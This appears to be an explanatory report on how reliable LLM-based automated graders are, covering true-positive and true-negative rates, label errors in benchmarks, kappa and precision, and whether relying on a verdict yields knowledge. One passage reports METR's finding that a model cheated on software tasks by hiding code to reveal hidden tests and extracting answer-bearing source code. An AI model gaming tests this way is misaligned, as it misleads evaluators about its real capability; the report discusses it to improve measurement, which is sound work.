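# How reliable automated graders are, and whether their verdicts count as knowledge

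## What an automated grader does and what knowing its verdict would require

An automated grader is an AI model that marks the output of an AI model, usually a different one. It receives an answer, usually with the question and some instructions, and returns a verdict: right or wrong, a score, or a choice of the better of two answers. The grader is nearly always a large language model (LLM), a system that learns to produce text from large amounts of text, so researchers often call it an "LLM judge" or "autograder". Developers use graders to test new models and compare them with old ones, often collecting very large numbers of verdicts. For *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) collected about 541,000 verdicts from 21 graders.

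How far a person may rely on such a verdict depends partly on how often the verdicts are right for that sort of answer, which is a statistical question. It also depends on whether someone who has only the verdict to go on is entitled to say they know the answer is right, which is a question for the theory of knowledge. Many users have not settled even the statistical question. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, cite a survey of text-generation research in which fewer than 8% of the studies with an LLM judge explicitly checked it against human judgement. According to *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026), most evaluation pipelines either treat the verdicts as the truth or apply rough corrections to them.

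### Why models grade models

Some answers can be graded without AI. A short script can check a multiple-choice answer against the key, and a programmer can run code against tests. Free text is harder to grade. Older automatic measures such as BLEU and ROUGE count the words and phrases an answer shares with a reference text, so a correct answer in unexpected words gets a low score. Human graders can handle paraphrase, but they are slow and must be paid.

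*Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, compares the time and cost of human and automated grading. Three administrative assistants each graded 47 school essays, which took about five hours and cost $300 per person. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, graded 47 essays in ten seconds for about $0.19 at July 2025 prices, and its scores came slightly closer to those of expert markers than the assistants' did. The pilot was tiny, and the $60 hourly wage was RAND's own rate. At the rate recommended by the crowdwork platform Prolific, each person would have cost about $80, still some 400 times the model's cost. The comparison also leaves out the money already paid to experts for the scores used to assess both the assistants and the model, a cost that automation does not remove.

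Automated graders are cheap enough to make large tests possible. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, advises its customers to prefer many questions with slightly noisier automatic grading over a few that people grade by hand. NAAIMES (2026), guidance from an international network for AI measurement, also lists consistency as an advantage, since evaluators can apply the same procedure to different models. But a grader with a fixed bias will apply that bias to every model too.

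### Pass or fail, a score, or a choice

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) established the practice of using language models as judges and included prompts for comparing two answers and for scoring one answer given a reference answer. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists three common formats: scoring a single response, comparing two responses, and grading against a reference.

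The simplest verdict is pass or fail against a reference answer. A prompt for it can be as short as this:

> Compare the proposed answer with the reference answer. Output TRUE if the proposed answer is correct, FALSE if it is not. Question: which number from 1 to 28, multiplied by 7, leaves remainder 1 on division by 29? Reference answer: 25. Proposed answer: 21.

The verdict should be FALSE, because 7 times 21 is 147, which leaves remainder 2 when divided by 29, while 7 times 25 is 175, which leaves remainder 1. The problem is reworded from one of the fourteen worked examples in Vaugrante and Hagendorff's longest prompt. That prompt also requires the grader to check the reasoning, so an answer of 25 should fail if the reasoning contains a serious mistake, even though it matches the reference.

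Some graders have a third option for answers that make no real attempt. The best-known prompt of this kind is the one for SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions from *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024). It sorts answers into correct, incorrect and not attempted. One of its examples, which *Seeking and Updating with Live Visual Knowledge* (2025) reprints, asks for the names of Barack Obama's children. An answer that gives both names and then expresses uncertainty still counts as correct. *Cortex* (2026) uses the same three labels in a much shorter prompt but puts uncertain answers into the third class, so the same answer could well be labelled not attempted. Both prompts treat the reference answer as the authority. A version in *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) explicitly tells the grader to use only the reference and the question, not anything else it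 may have learned in training.

Where answers can be better or worse by degrees, evaluators use a rubric. *Autorubric* (2026) defines this as a set of criteria together with descriptions of the levels of performance. A small one might look like this:

> Score the answer from 1 to 3. Give 3 if it states that ice is less dense than liquid water and explains why, 2 if it states the lower density without explaining it, and 1 otherwise. Question: why does ice float? Answer: because ice is less dense than liquid water.

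Here the verdict should be 2. Real rubrics are seldom this precise. Dev and colleagues gave their graders a six-point essay rubric that requires "outstanding" critical thinking at level 6, "strong" at level 5 and "competent" at level 4. Two careful experts could disagree about which adjective fits an essay, and it is then unclear what would make a verdict of 5 true.

The remaining form is a choice between two answers:

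> Output the letter of the better answer. Question: Why does ice float? Answer A: Ice is less dense than liquid water. Answer B: Water expands as it freezes, which makes ice less dense than the liquid.

The verdict should be B, because B gives a reason and A gives only the fact. Longer prompts add steps. For example, *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reprints the Arena-Hard benchmark's prompt, which has the grader write its own answer before comparing both candidates with it. Choosing B doesn't establish that B is correct, since the better of two answers may still be wrong. The format is also of little use, as Dev and colleagues point out, when there is no second answer to compare.

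### A thousand answers

Pass-or-fail verdicts are the easiest to reason about, because each one is true or false once someone has settled the correct answer. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 600 right. A grader marks all 1,000 answers, passing 95% of the correct ones and failing 70% of the incorrect ones.

| | Grader passes | Grader fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 570 | 30 | 600 |
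| Incorrect answers | 120 | 280 | 400 |
| Total | 690 | 310 | 1,000 |

This grader's *true-positive rate* is the share of correct answers that it passes, here 570 / 600 = 95%. Its *true-negative rate* is the share of incorrect answers that it fails, here 280 / 400 = 70%. Some papers, including *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, instead use the false-positive rate, the share of incorrect answers that the grader passes, which is 100% minus the true-negative rate, here 30%.

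The numbers in the table are invented, but the imbalance between the two kinds of error is realistic. Of the grader's 150 errors, 120 (80%) are wrong passes. Vaugrante and Hagendorff had ten models grade answers to 600 very hard questions, using three prompts of different lengths and two settings for how much the model reasons before it answers. Wrong passes made up 81.3% of the errors with the shortest prompt and 52.4% with the longest, while accuracy hardly changed. Their graders were right 96.5% of the time on average, compared with 85% for the grader in the table, but the 96.5% is probably too high because the "correct" label for 553 of the 600 items was simply the majority verdict of the graders being tested.

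The share of errors that are wrong passes is a flawed description of a grader because it depends on the answers being graded. Suppose the grader in the table marks a more capable model, one with 900 correct answers in 1,000. It will wrongly fail 45 answers and wrongly pass 30, so only 40% of its errors will be wrong passes. Its true-positive and true-negative rates will still be 95% and 70%, which makes them better measures, provided that the new answers are no harder to grade than the old ones.

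A person who relies on the grader sees only the table's totals, 690 passes and 310 fails, and would conclude that the model scored 69% when it actually scored 60%. Asking more questions, as Anthropic advises, would not correct this error. Ten thousand answers of the same kind would still give about 69%, with less random variation.

### Belief, truth and luck

To believe a claim is to think it is true. A claim is true if things are as it describes, regardless of who believes it. *Justification* is good grounds for a belief, such as evidence or a trustworthy source. *Knowledge* requires at least a true belief, so a person can't know that answer 17 is correct if it is incorrect or if they have no opinion about it.

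Knowledge requires more than true belief, however. Suppose a user cannot follow answer 17 and tosses a coin to decide whether to accept it. The coin lands heads, so the user believes the answer is correct, and it happens to be one of the 600 correct ones. The belief is true, but hardly anyone would say that the user knew, because the coin was just as likely to land heads if the answer was wrong.

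The traditional remedy is to define knowledge as *justified* true belief. Philosophers disagree about what makes a belief justified. Reliabilists, for example, hold that it must come from a process that yields mostly true beliefs. Edmund Gettier's cases, in which a justified belief is true by luck, persuaded many philosophers that the definition needs repair. For now, it is enough to say that a person who knows something is right about it, and not by luck.

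Suppose the user now reads the grader's verdict on answer 17 instead of tossing the coin, and the verdict is "pass". The grader is certainly better than the coin, since it passes 30% of incorrect answers and the coin would pass half. It is much less clear whether the improvement is large enough to turn a true belief into knowledge.

### Three questions about one verdict

Three questions are easy to confuse: whether the verdict is right, whether the grader is reliable, and whether the person who relies on the verdict knows that the answer is right.

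Whether the verdict on answer 17 is right depends only on answer 17. Evaluators check the verdict against a *trusted label*, a judgement they take as correct, which may come from an expert, a proof or an answer key. Reliability is a property of the grader's whole way of working and can be seen only over many cases. Even a very reliable grader makes some mistakes. An unreliable grader can often be right, since a program that passed everything would grade 600 of the 1,000 answers in the example correctly. Knowledge also depends on a person's grounds for believing the verdict. Two users may read the same correct "pass" from the same grader, but one has checked the grader against several hundred trusted labels, while the other picked it because it was cheap.

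This report asks what the person using the grader can know. Whether a language model can believe or know anything is a separate dispute that the user doesn't have to settle, much as someone can learn the temperature from a thermometer without supposing that the thermometer knows it.

It also matters whether the person's claim is about one answer ("answer 17 is correct") or a total ("the model got about 600 of the 1,000 right"). A user who knows the grader's two rates may be able to make a good estimate of the total from 690 passes without being able to tell which of the passed answers are wrong. Another user may check answer 17 by hand and know that it is correct but have no idea of the total. Someone choosing between two models needs the total, while a doctor acting on a single piece of medical advice needs to know whether that advice is correct.

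### Words with two meanings

Philosophers use several of the terms in this subject differently from statisticians and AI researchers, and "reliability" causes the most confusion. Norman and colleagues use it in their title in the sense familiar from psychological testing, where a reliable test gives the same result twice. They observe that a grader that always chose the first answer would score perfectly on such a measure, though its verdicts would be worthless. They also report agreement with human labels, corrected for chance. The title of *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) instead distinguishes reliability from consistency. Dev, Sloan and colleagues (2026) use the word more broadly still in *Judge Reliability Harness*, where "reliability concerns" include bias towards long answers and badly judged confidence. This report uses the philosophers' sense, which concerns whether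 the verdicts are true.

| Word | In statistics and AI research | In the theory of knowledge | Usage from here on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Often, giving the same result again | Yielding mostly true beliefs | *Reliability* is the share of verdicts that are true over a stated range of cases; *repeatability* is giving the same verdict again on the same item |
| Sensitivity | The true-positive rate; also, how much a grader's verdicts change with the wording of the prompt | Had the claim been false, the person would not have believed it | *True-positive rate* for the statistic; *sensitivity condition* for the requirement on knowledge |
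| Safety | Preventing harm from AI systems | The belief could not easily have been false | *Safety condition* for the requirement on knowledge |
| Calibration | A match between stated confidence and how often it is right; also, adjusting a grader to agree with experts | A match between a person's degrees of belief and how often such beliefs are true | *Calibrated confidence*: verdicts at 80% confidence are right 80% of the time |

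The definition of reliability includes the words "over a stated range of cases" because a grader's accuracy depends on which answers it grades. The grader in the example correctly grades 85% of the 1,000 answers, but only 70% of the incorrect ones. If it graded the more capable model, which gets 900 answers correct, its overall accuracy would rise to 92.5%.

"Sensitivity" has nearly opposite meanings in statistics and philosophy. In statistics, a grader's sensitivity is the share of correct answers it marks correct, which is 95% here. In philosophy, a user's belief that an answer is correct is sensitive if the user would not have held it had the answer been incorrect. The relevant figure for that is the grader's true-negative rate, the share of incorrect answers it marks incorrect, which is 70%.

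## Decide what counts as correct and collect trusted labels

The table of 1,000 answers came with the correct labels. A real user has to collect trusted labels for at least a sample of the answers before estimating the grader's two rates. The meaning of those rates depends on where the labels come from.

### Choosing a standard

| Source of the label | What it can settle | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
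| Formal proof or program test | Whether a statement follows from the axioms, or code passes the tests | Whether the formal statement or the tests match what someone wanted |
| Answer key | Whether an answer matches the key | Whether the key is right |
| Expert judgement | Whether a competent person accepts the answer after examining it | What to do when competent people differ |
| Human preference | Which answer people like better | Whether either answer is correct |

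Proofs and tests give the most reliable labels because a computer can run the check and anyone can repeat it. They only work for problems whose solutions are easier to check than to find, such as factoring a large number, where multiplying the proposed factors shows whether they are right. The research organisation Epoch AI points out that unsolved mathematical problems have no known answers to grade against, so existing benchmarks (standard test sets) of them only include problems whose solutions are easy to check. Medical advice and essays are harder to check, so somebody qualified has to read them.

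Preference labels are easier to collect, since almost anyone can say which of two answers they like. But someone who can't follow two proofs may choose the one that is better laid out, and a grader that also favors better layout will match that person's label whether or not the chosen proof is valid.

Norman and colleagues tested their 21 graders on 2,391 MT-Bench comparisons labelled by human preference and 350 JudgeBench items labelled for objective correctness. On MT-Bench, leaving out ties, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B agreed with the human label 84.1% of the time and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro 84.9%. On JudgeBench, Llama scored 66.4% and Gemini 96.4%. Ranked by agreement corrected for chance, Llama fell from fifth on MT-Bench to twentieth on JudgeBench. The two benchmarks also contain different questions, so harder material may explain part of the fall, but a user who had picked Llama for its MT-Bench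 score would have had no warning of it.

It is hard to decide when a preference label is wrong. *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026) looked for errors in the test portion of HH-RLHF, a collection of human preferences between chatbot answers, and used AI models to decide which labels were mistaken. Gemini 3.1 Pro confirmed 191 errors. At least two of the three models agreed on 118 of them, and all three on only 38, mainly because some models were stricter about what counted as an error. No expert checked which model was strict enough.

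### Deciding what to count as a success

People can agree on what a model did and still disagree about its score. In June 2026, METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks to estimate its *50% time horizon* (METR, 2026). This is the length of task that the model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would take. But the model often cheated. In some runs it concealed code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests, and in one task it extracted source code that detailed the expected answer.

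| Treatment of cheating runs | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. The middle interval is so wide because discarding the cheating runs left no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate.

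The same choice would matter less in the example of 1,000 answers. Suppose the model had copied 50 of its 600 correct answers from a leaked key. Its score would be 60% if the copied answers counted as successes, 55% if they counted as failures, and 57.9% if the evaluator dropped them. Which score is right depends on what it is for. Someone who wants to know what the model can do unaided should not count copied answers as successes.

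Evaluators should write such rules down before they see the results. Otherwise, they could choose the rule that gives the result they like. The rules should also cover answers that hedge, break off halfway, or reach the right number by faulty reasoning.

### Errors in tests and answer keys

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems taken from real bug reports. A model's fix counts as correct only if it passes tests that the model can't see. OpenAI built the set in 2024 by having three software engineers review each of 1,699 problems and keeping the sound ones. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a second review, covering 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six engineers re-examined each problem, and they found serious faults in the tests or the problem description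 in 59.4% of them.

In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests were too narrow. For example, one set of tests imports a function called `get_annotation`, which isn't named in the problem description, so a working fix that uses another name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests were too wide, checking for features that the description left out. For example, one set of tests covers three bugs when the description covers only one.

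The 59.4% figure does not apply to all 500 problems, because OpenAI chose the 138 for being hard to pass. If the other 362 were all sound, the rate for the whole set would be about 16%. An audit of failures is also a poor way to find the opposite fault, tests that accept bad code. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026) cites UTBoost, a project that added tests to SWE-bench and exposed incorrect fixes that had passed the original tests.

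Answer keys written by experts can be just as bad. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems, written and reviewed by mathematicians. Epoch AI, which runs it, once reported that second reviews of a random subsample had found errors in about 1 problem in 20. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Human review followed, and the update of 12 June addressed errors in 42% of problems, correcting 135 and removing 12, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026).

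Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that the new version showed "a significant increase in AI math capabilities". We would expect such an increase if models had been giving correct answers that were marked wrong because of errors in the old key. Such errors matter more as models improve. If a tenth of the answers in a key are wrong, a model that can solve 5% of the problems loses little, but even a perfect model can score only about 90%.

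Some benchmarks are less faulty. *Jais 3* (2026) cites estimates that at least 3.3% of labels are wrong on average across ten standard test sets, and that 6.49% of the questions in MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam, contain errors. A benchmark can also have a correct answer key but a faulty rule for comparing answers with it. In *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025), people checked the first 100 questions of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, as one popular test suite scored them. About 30 were invalid, of which one had a wrong answer in the key, one was ambiguous, and the rest had grading faults.

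Finding the same label in two benchmarks is weak evidence that the label is correct. Land and Bikel (2026) explain in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* that developers often build new benchmarks from old ones and copy their errors.

Label errors distort how we measure a grader as well as a model. Suppose 5% of the trusted labels in the running example are wrong, at random. Then 30 of the 600 correct answers are labelled "incorrect", and 20 of the 400 incorrect answers are labelled "correct". Of the 410 answers labelled "incorrect", the grader marks about 268 as incorrect (70% of the 380 that really are incorrect, plus 5% of the 30 that aren't). Its true-negative rate therefore appears to be 65% instead of 70%, and by the same reasoning its true-positive rate appears to be 93% instead of 95%.

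Random errors in the labels therefore make this grader look worse than it is. It can look better than it is if it tends to make the same mistakes as the people or models that produced the labels, and no one can detect this from the figures.

### Answers on which competent people differ

Some items have no single correct label. Whether a comment is "toxic" may depend on who reads it, and two informed readers can disagree without either being wrong. Evaluators usually make each rater choose one option and treat the most common choice as the correct label.

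*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) compares "forced choice", in which raters must pick one option, with a "response set", in which they mark every option they find reasonable. The paper models forced answers as O = F(Eθ), where θ describes the sets of options that careful raters would endorse, E adds errors from inattention, and F turns each set into a single pick. θ can't be recovered from O alone. If 60% of raters label a text "toxic", 60% may be sure it is toxic and 40% sure it isn't, or all of them may find both answers reasonable and 60% happen to pick "toxic".

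Forcing raters to choose one label for unclear comments can lead a user to pick the wrong grader. For example, a test set might have 100 comments, of which 60 are clear and 40 could reasonably go either way. When forced to choose, most people call the 40 unclear ones "not toxic". Grader A gets all 60 clear comments right but calls the unclear ones toxic, so it matches the majority label on 60 comments. Grader B gets 10 of the clear comments wrong but calls the unclear ones "not toxic", so it matches on 90. The user picks B, even though B gave ten unreasonable verdicts and A gave none.

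These numbers are invented, but the effect also appears in real data. The final version of the paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, covers 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models. Forced-choice validation selected graders that performed up to 31% worse than those selected with response sets.

The remedy is to let labellers mark more than one option, or to add a "maybe" option. For pass-or-fail verdicts, that means a third label for unsettled answers. The user should report how many items get this label, because an item on which either verdict counts as right can't test the grader. If somebody must still act on an unsettled item, for example by hiding a comment or leaving it up, they have to decide what share of raters is enough. Guerdan and colleagues call that cutoff a policy decision, and collecting more labels won't settle it.

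### Drawing and labelling the sample

The answers to label should be drawn from the outputs the grader will mark, ideally at random. Rates measured on a public benchmark may not carry over to these outputs, as Llama's fall from fifth to twentieth suggests. If the user wants to compare two models, the sample should include answers from both.

The sample also needs enough incorrect answers, because the true-negative rate is measured only on those. With *n* incorrect answers and a measured rate *p*, the 95% margin of error is roughly 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For 100 incorrect answers and a rate of 70%, that is 1.96 × √(0.7 × 0.3/100), or about 0.09, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 61% to 79%. The grader could then wrongly pass between 84 and 156 of the 400 incorrect answers in the example.

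| Incorrect answers labelled | Margin of error at a rate of 70% | Random sample needed if 40% of answers are incorrect | Random sample needed if 10% are incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 18 points | about 63 | 250 |
| 100 | 9 points | 250 | 1,000 |
| 400 | 4.5 points | 1,000 | 4,000 |

Halving the margin of error takes four times as many labels. Good models also take more work to check than poor ones, because labellers must read many correct answers to find each incorrect one.

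A user can save some of this work by labelling a larger share of the answers the grader failed, most of which will be incorrect. Suppose experts label 100 of the 690 passes and 100 of the 310 fails. They should find about 17 incorrect answers among the passes and 90 among the fails. Each labelled pass stands for 6.9 answers and each labelled fail for 3.1, so about 117 passes and 279 fails are incorrect. The estimated true-negative rate is therefore 279/396, or 70%. Using the raw counts would give 90/107, or 84%, which is too high because fails are overrepresented in the sample. The margin of error on the weighted estimate is again about nine points, but it takes 200 labels instead of 250.

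Labellers should not see the grader's verdict or which model wrote the answer. Someone who sees "pass" beside a long proof may be inclined to accept it, which would raise agreement between labeller and grader without improving the grader. Where the budget allows, two people should label each answer independently, and a third should settle disagreements. The history of SWE-bench Verified suggests that even three reviewers miss a lot.

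AI models can help find doubtful labels, as they did for FrontierMath. When the GSM8K study used OpenAI's o1 model to look for invalid questions, 98% of those it flagged were invalid. But searching for disagreements between models and labels will miss any mistake that both share. *Jais 3* acknowledges a similar gap in its audit, which could not detect defects in items that all the selected models had answered "correctly". Human reviewers should therefore also check a random sample of the unflagged items.

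### What a user can do without labels

Experts may be unavailable, or too expensive to use on every candidate grader. In *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026) tried to narrow the list of candidates before any expert graded anything. They trained two small models to coach dental hygiene students. Five graders then scored 1,200 of the models' responses on seven qualities, including correctness, relevance and safety.

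Some faults could be found without a dental expert. The length limit had cut off 35 responses, nearly all of which had run on into repeated, unrelated or made-up text. On a scale from 0 to 1, four of the graders scored these responses 0.37 to 0.55 lower for relevance than comparable complete ones. The fifth, Granite-4.2-30B, gave them 0.979 on average, against 0.992 for the complete ones. A user who needs a grader to detect irrelevant text has good reason to reject Granite-4.2-30B.

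DeShong and colleagues dropped Granite for a different reason. On six of the seven qualities, its rankings of the responses agreed less with those of two larger commercial graders than those two graders' rankings agreed with each other. This is weaker evidence, because the grader that disagrees with the others may be right. The researchers note that the low agreement may also be partly due to Granite giving nearly every response top marks.

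The four remaining graders could still be inaccurate. Graders can agree because they share a bias, and the researchers state that their checks do not validate a grader's accuracy. The average correctness score for one of the coaches ranged from 0.73 to 0.95 depending on the grader, while no grader's scores for the two coaches differed by more than 0.04.

The graders also had to flag responses that contained invented or unsupported claims. Of 400 responses from the fully trained coaches, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol flagged 121, including 39 that no other grader flagged. The researchers could not tell whether it had caught errors that the other four missed or had flagged sound responses. They plan to have experts who have not seen the graders' scores review the 39.

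## Measure how often the verdicts match the correct answers

Once experts have labelled a sample of answers, the user can compare the grader's verdicts with the labels. Researchers usually summarise the comparison with one number, either accuracy, Cohen's kappa or balanced accuracy. Each leaves out something the user may need, and none gives the chance that a particular "pass" verdict is correct.

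### Accuracy, kappa and balanced accuracy

*Accuracy* is the share of verdicts that match the trusted labels, which is 85% for the grader in the running example.

A grader can have high accuracy without detecting any errors. The more capable model gets 900 of 1,000 answers right, so a program that passes everything would be 90% accurate on them. A grader with true-positive and true-negative rates of 80% would be only 80% accurate on the same answers, and anyone choosing by accuracy would pick the program.

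*Cohen's kappa* deals with this by subtracting the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement, 0.85. The chance agreement, *p*ₑ, is how often the grader would be right if it still passed 69% of the answers and failed 31%, but chose them at random. It would correctly pass 0.69 × 0.60 = 0.414 of all the answers and correctly fail 0.31 × 0.40 = 0.124, so *p*ₑ is 0.538. Kappa is then (0.85 − 0.538) / (1 − 0.538), or 0.68. A perfect grader would score 1, and the program that passes everything scores 0.

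It is hard to tell from a kappa how many errors a grader makes. On Landis and Koch's widely used scale, 0.68 counts as "substantial" agreement, yet this grader passes 30% of the incorrect answers.

Kappa also depends on how common each label is. RewardBench is an extreme case. It has 2,981 pairs of answers, with one answer in each pair labelled as better, and the standard software always puts the better answer first, so the right verdict is always "A". A grader that picks A 95% of the time then has an observed agreement of 95% and a chance agreement of 95%, so its kappa is zero. Any other grader that makes at least one mistake also has a kappa of zero. When Norman and colleagues shuffled the order of the answers, their 21 graders had kappas between 0.62 and 0.90.

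*Balanced accuracy* is the average of the true-positive and true-negative rates, here (95% + 70%) / 2 = 82.5%. If those two rates stay the same, it doesn't change with the share of answers that are correct, and the program that passes everything gets only 50%. But it doesn't distinguish between the two kinds of error. A grader with a true-positive rate of 70% and a true-negative rate of 95% would also score 82.5%. On the 1,000 answers, it would wrongly pass 20 instead of 120, and wrongly fail 180 instead of 30. Someone checking medical advice might well prefer this grader, while someone looking for promising ideas to examine by hand might prefer the original one.

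For pass-or-fail grading, it is therefore best to report the two rates, along with the number of labelled answers used to calculate each. Readers can calculate accuracy, balanced accuracy and kappa from the rates and the share of correct answers, but they can't recover the rates from any one of those measures.

### What a pass is worth

A user who reads "pass" wants to know how likely the answer is to be correct. In the running example, 570 of the 690 answers that passed are correct, or 83%. This figure, often called precision, depends on the model being graded as well as on the grader. The table shows how it changes when the same grader, with the same two rates, marks models of different ability.

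| Share of answers that are correct | Accuracy | Kappa | Share of passes that are right | Share of fails that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 75% | 0.45 | 44% | 98% |
| 60% | 85% | 0.68 | 83% | 90% |
| 90% | 92.5% | 0.61 | 97% | 61% |

If *s* is the share of answers that are correct, the share of passes that are right is:

0.95*s* / (0.95*s* + 0.30(1 − *s*))

The numerator counts the correct answers that pass, and the denominator adds the incorrect answers that pass. If a model gets 20% of 1,000 answers right, 800 are incorrect. The grader passes 240 of those and 190 of the 200 correct ones, so most of the answers it passes are incorrect. This is true for any model that gets fewer than about 24% of its answers right.

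The opposite is true of fails. The strong model gives only 100 incorrect answers, of which the grader fails 70, but the grader also fails 45 of the 900 correct ones. If a developer used this grader to find the strong model's mistakes, about two-fifths of the failed answers they read would be correct.

If 60% of answers are correct, the odds that a given answer is correct are 3 to 2 before the verdict. A pass multiplies the odds by 0.95/0.30, or about 3.2, and a fail divides them by 0.70/0.05, or 14, whatever the starting odds. A fail from this grader is much stronger evidence than a pass because the grader so rarely fails a correct answer, even though it is worse at recognizing incorrect answers than correct ones.

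The share of correct answers can also vary within a single test. Suppose half of the 1,000 questions are easy and half are hard, and the model gets 450 of the easy ones right but only 150 of the hard ones. If the grader's rates are the same for both halves, 97% of its passes on easy questions are right, but only 58% of its passes on hard questions are. The overall figure is still 83%, which is too high to use for a pass on a hard question. The true figure for hard questions is probably even lower than 58%, since answers to hard questions tend to be harder to grade.

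### A strict grader

The grader in the running example is lenient, but in *Beyond Case Law*, Chae, Yeom and colleagues (2026) found a strict one. They tested language models on South Korean fire-safety regulations, using questions people had sent to the National Fire Agency. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, compared each answer with the agency's official reply and returned 1 or 0. To check its grading, two of the researchers graded a set of GPT-4o's own answers by hand.

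| | Humans: correct | Humans: incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| Grader passes | 61.2% | 0.9% |
| Grader fails | 10.8% | 27.1% |

The accuracy is 88.3%, close to the 85% in the running example, but here the errors are mostly correct answers marked wrong, the opposite of that example. The true-positive rate is 61.2/72.0, or 85%, and the true-negative rate is 27.1/28.0, or 97%. Of the passes, 98.6% are right, compared with 71.5% of the fails. The model would score 62% under this grader, ten points below the human figure.

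Chae and colleagues attribute many of the grader's incorrect fails to short official replies. The grader treated the reply as the complete answer and marked the model down for giving more detail. It also failed some answers that were consistent with the facts but lacked specifics, though the human raters accepted them. Better reference answers or clearer instructions might therefore make the grader less strict.

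With these two rates, a pass for a weak model would be much more reliable than one from the lenient grader. If only 20% of the model's answers were correct, 87% of the passes would be right, instead of 44%. But if 90% of the answers were correct, only about 42% of the fails would be right.

These rates are less certain than they look. The results are percentages without the number of answers they are based on, so a reader can't calculate a margin of error. The raters were not legal specialists, although they could consult the official reply and the relevant regulations. GPT-4o was grading its own answers, and it might grade another model's differently.

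### Twenty-one graders on three benchmarks

In March and April 2026, Norman and colleagues ran 21 graders from nine providers on MT-Bench, JudgeBench and RewardBench. All three benchmarks contain pairs of answers, labeled by preference in MT-Bench and by correctness in JudgeBench. The table gives the kappas and ranks of seven of the graders.

| Grader | MT-Bench | JudgeBench | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
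| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.51 (1st) | 0.84 (2nd) | 0.90 (1st) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.49 (2nd) | 0.88 (1st) | 0.88 (4th) |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.49 (3rd) | 0.55 (13th) | 0.83 (12th) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.47 (5th) | 0.28 (20th) | 0.77 (17th) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.44 (13th) | 0.63 (8th) | 0.89 (2nd) |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 0.43 (17th) | 0.72 (5th) | 0.83 (10th) |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.41 (18th) | 0.29 (19th) | 0.62 (21st) |
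| Range for all 21 | 0.38 to 0.51 | 0.27 to 0.88 | 0.62 to 0.90 |

Eleven of the 21 graders moved at least four places in the rankings between benchmarks. MiniMax M2.7 would look like a poor choice on MT-Bench and a good one on JudgeBench. Norman and colleagues write that Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 stayed in the top three on every benchmark, but Opus is fourth in their own RewardBench ranking.

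Some of the movement is probably chance. On MT-Bench, neighboring graders differ by less than 0.01 in kappa on average, and the paper gives no margins of error. With 2,391 comparisons, the margin on a raw agreement of 84% is at least 1.5 points, which is enough to reorder much of the table. The larger falls are harder to attribute to chance. Llama's raw agreement was about 18 points lower on JudgeBench than on MT-Bench, and the margin for JudgeBench's 350 items is only about five points.

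Norman and colleagues also ran most of the graders three to five times on the same items. Qwen 3 8B, a small model from Alibaba, had the highest repeatability, 0.992 on a scale where 1 is perfect. But on JudgeBench it reversed its verdict on 37% of the items when the two answers swapped places, and its kappa there was the third lowest. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a repeatability of 0.988 and reversed its verdict on 22% of JudgeBench items after the swap.

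The paper's main measure of position bias is less trustworthy. It is the distance between 50% and the share of comparisons won by the first answer, with each pair shown in both orders. Without ties, it can't exceed half the share of verdicts that reverse when the order changes. Qwen reversed 19% of its MT-Bench verdicts, so its score should be at most 0.095, but it was 0.192. Either the measure was calculated differently from its definition or it included many ties. The reversal rates are easier to interpret, and they support the same conclusion about Qwen.

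The study has other limits. It covers models available by April 2026, and developers have released stronger ones since. Every grader used the same English prompt template for comparing answers. Norman and colleagues also switched off or cut short the built-in reasoning of most models that have it, so the graders would work under similar conditions. A user who leaves reasoning on, or who asks for pass-or-fail verdicts against a reference answer, may get quite different results.

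### Why the MT-Bench kappas are so low

The paper's main claim is that raw agreement overstates how well graders do. On MT-Bench, the kappas are 34 to 41 points below the raw agreement. For example, Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with the human label 84.9% of the time, but its kappa was only 0.51. The paper attributes the gap to chance agreement, which is about one third if the three possible labels in MT-Bench comparisons (A, B or a tie) are equally common.

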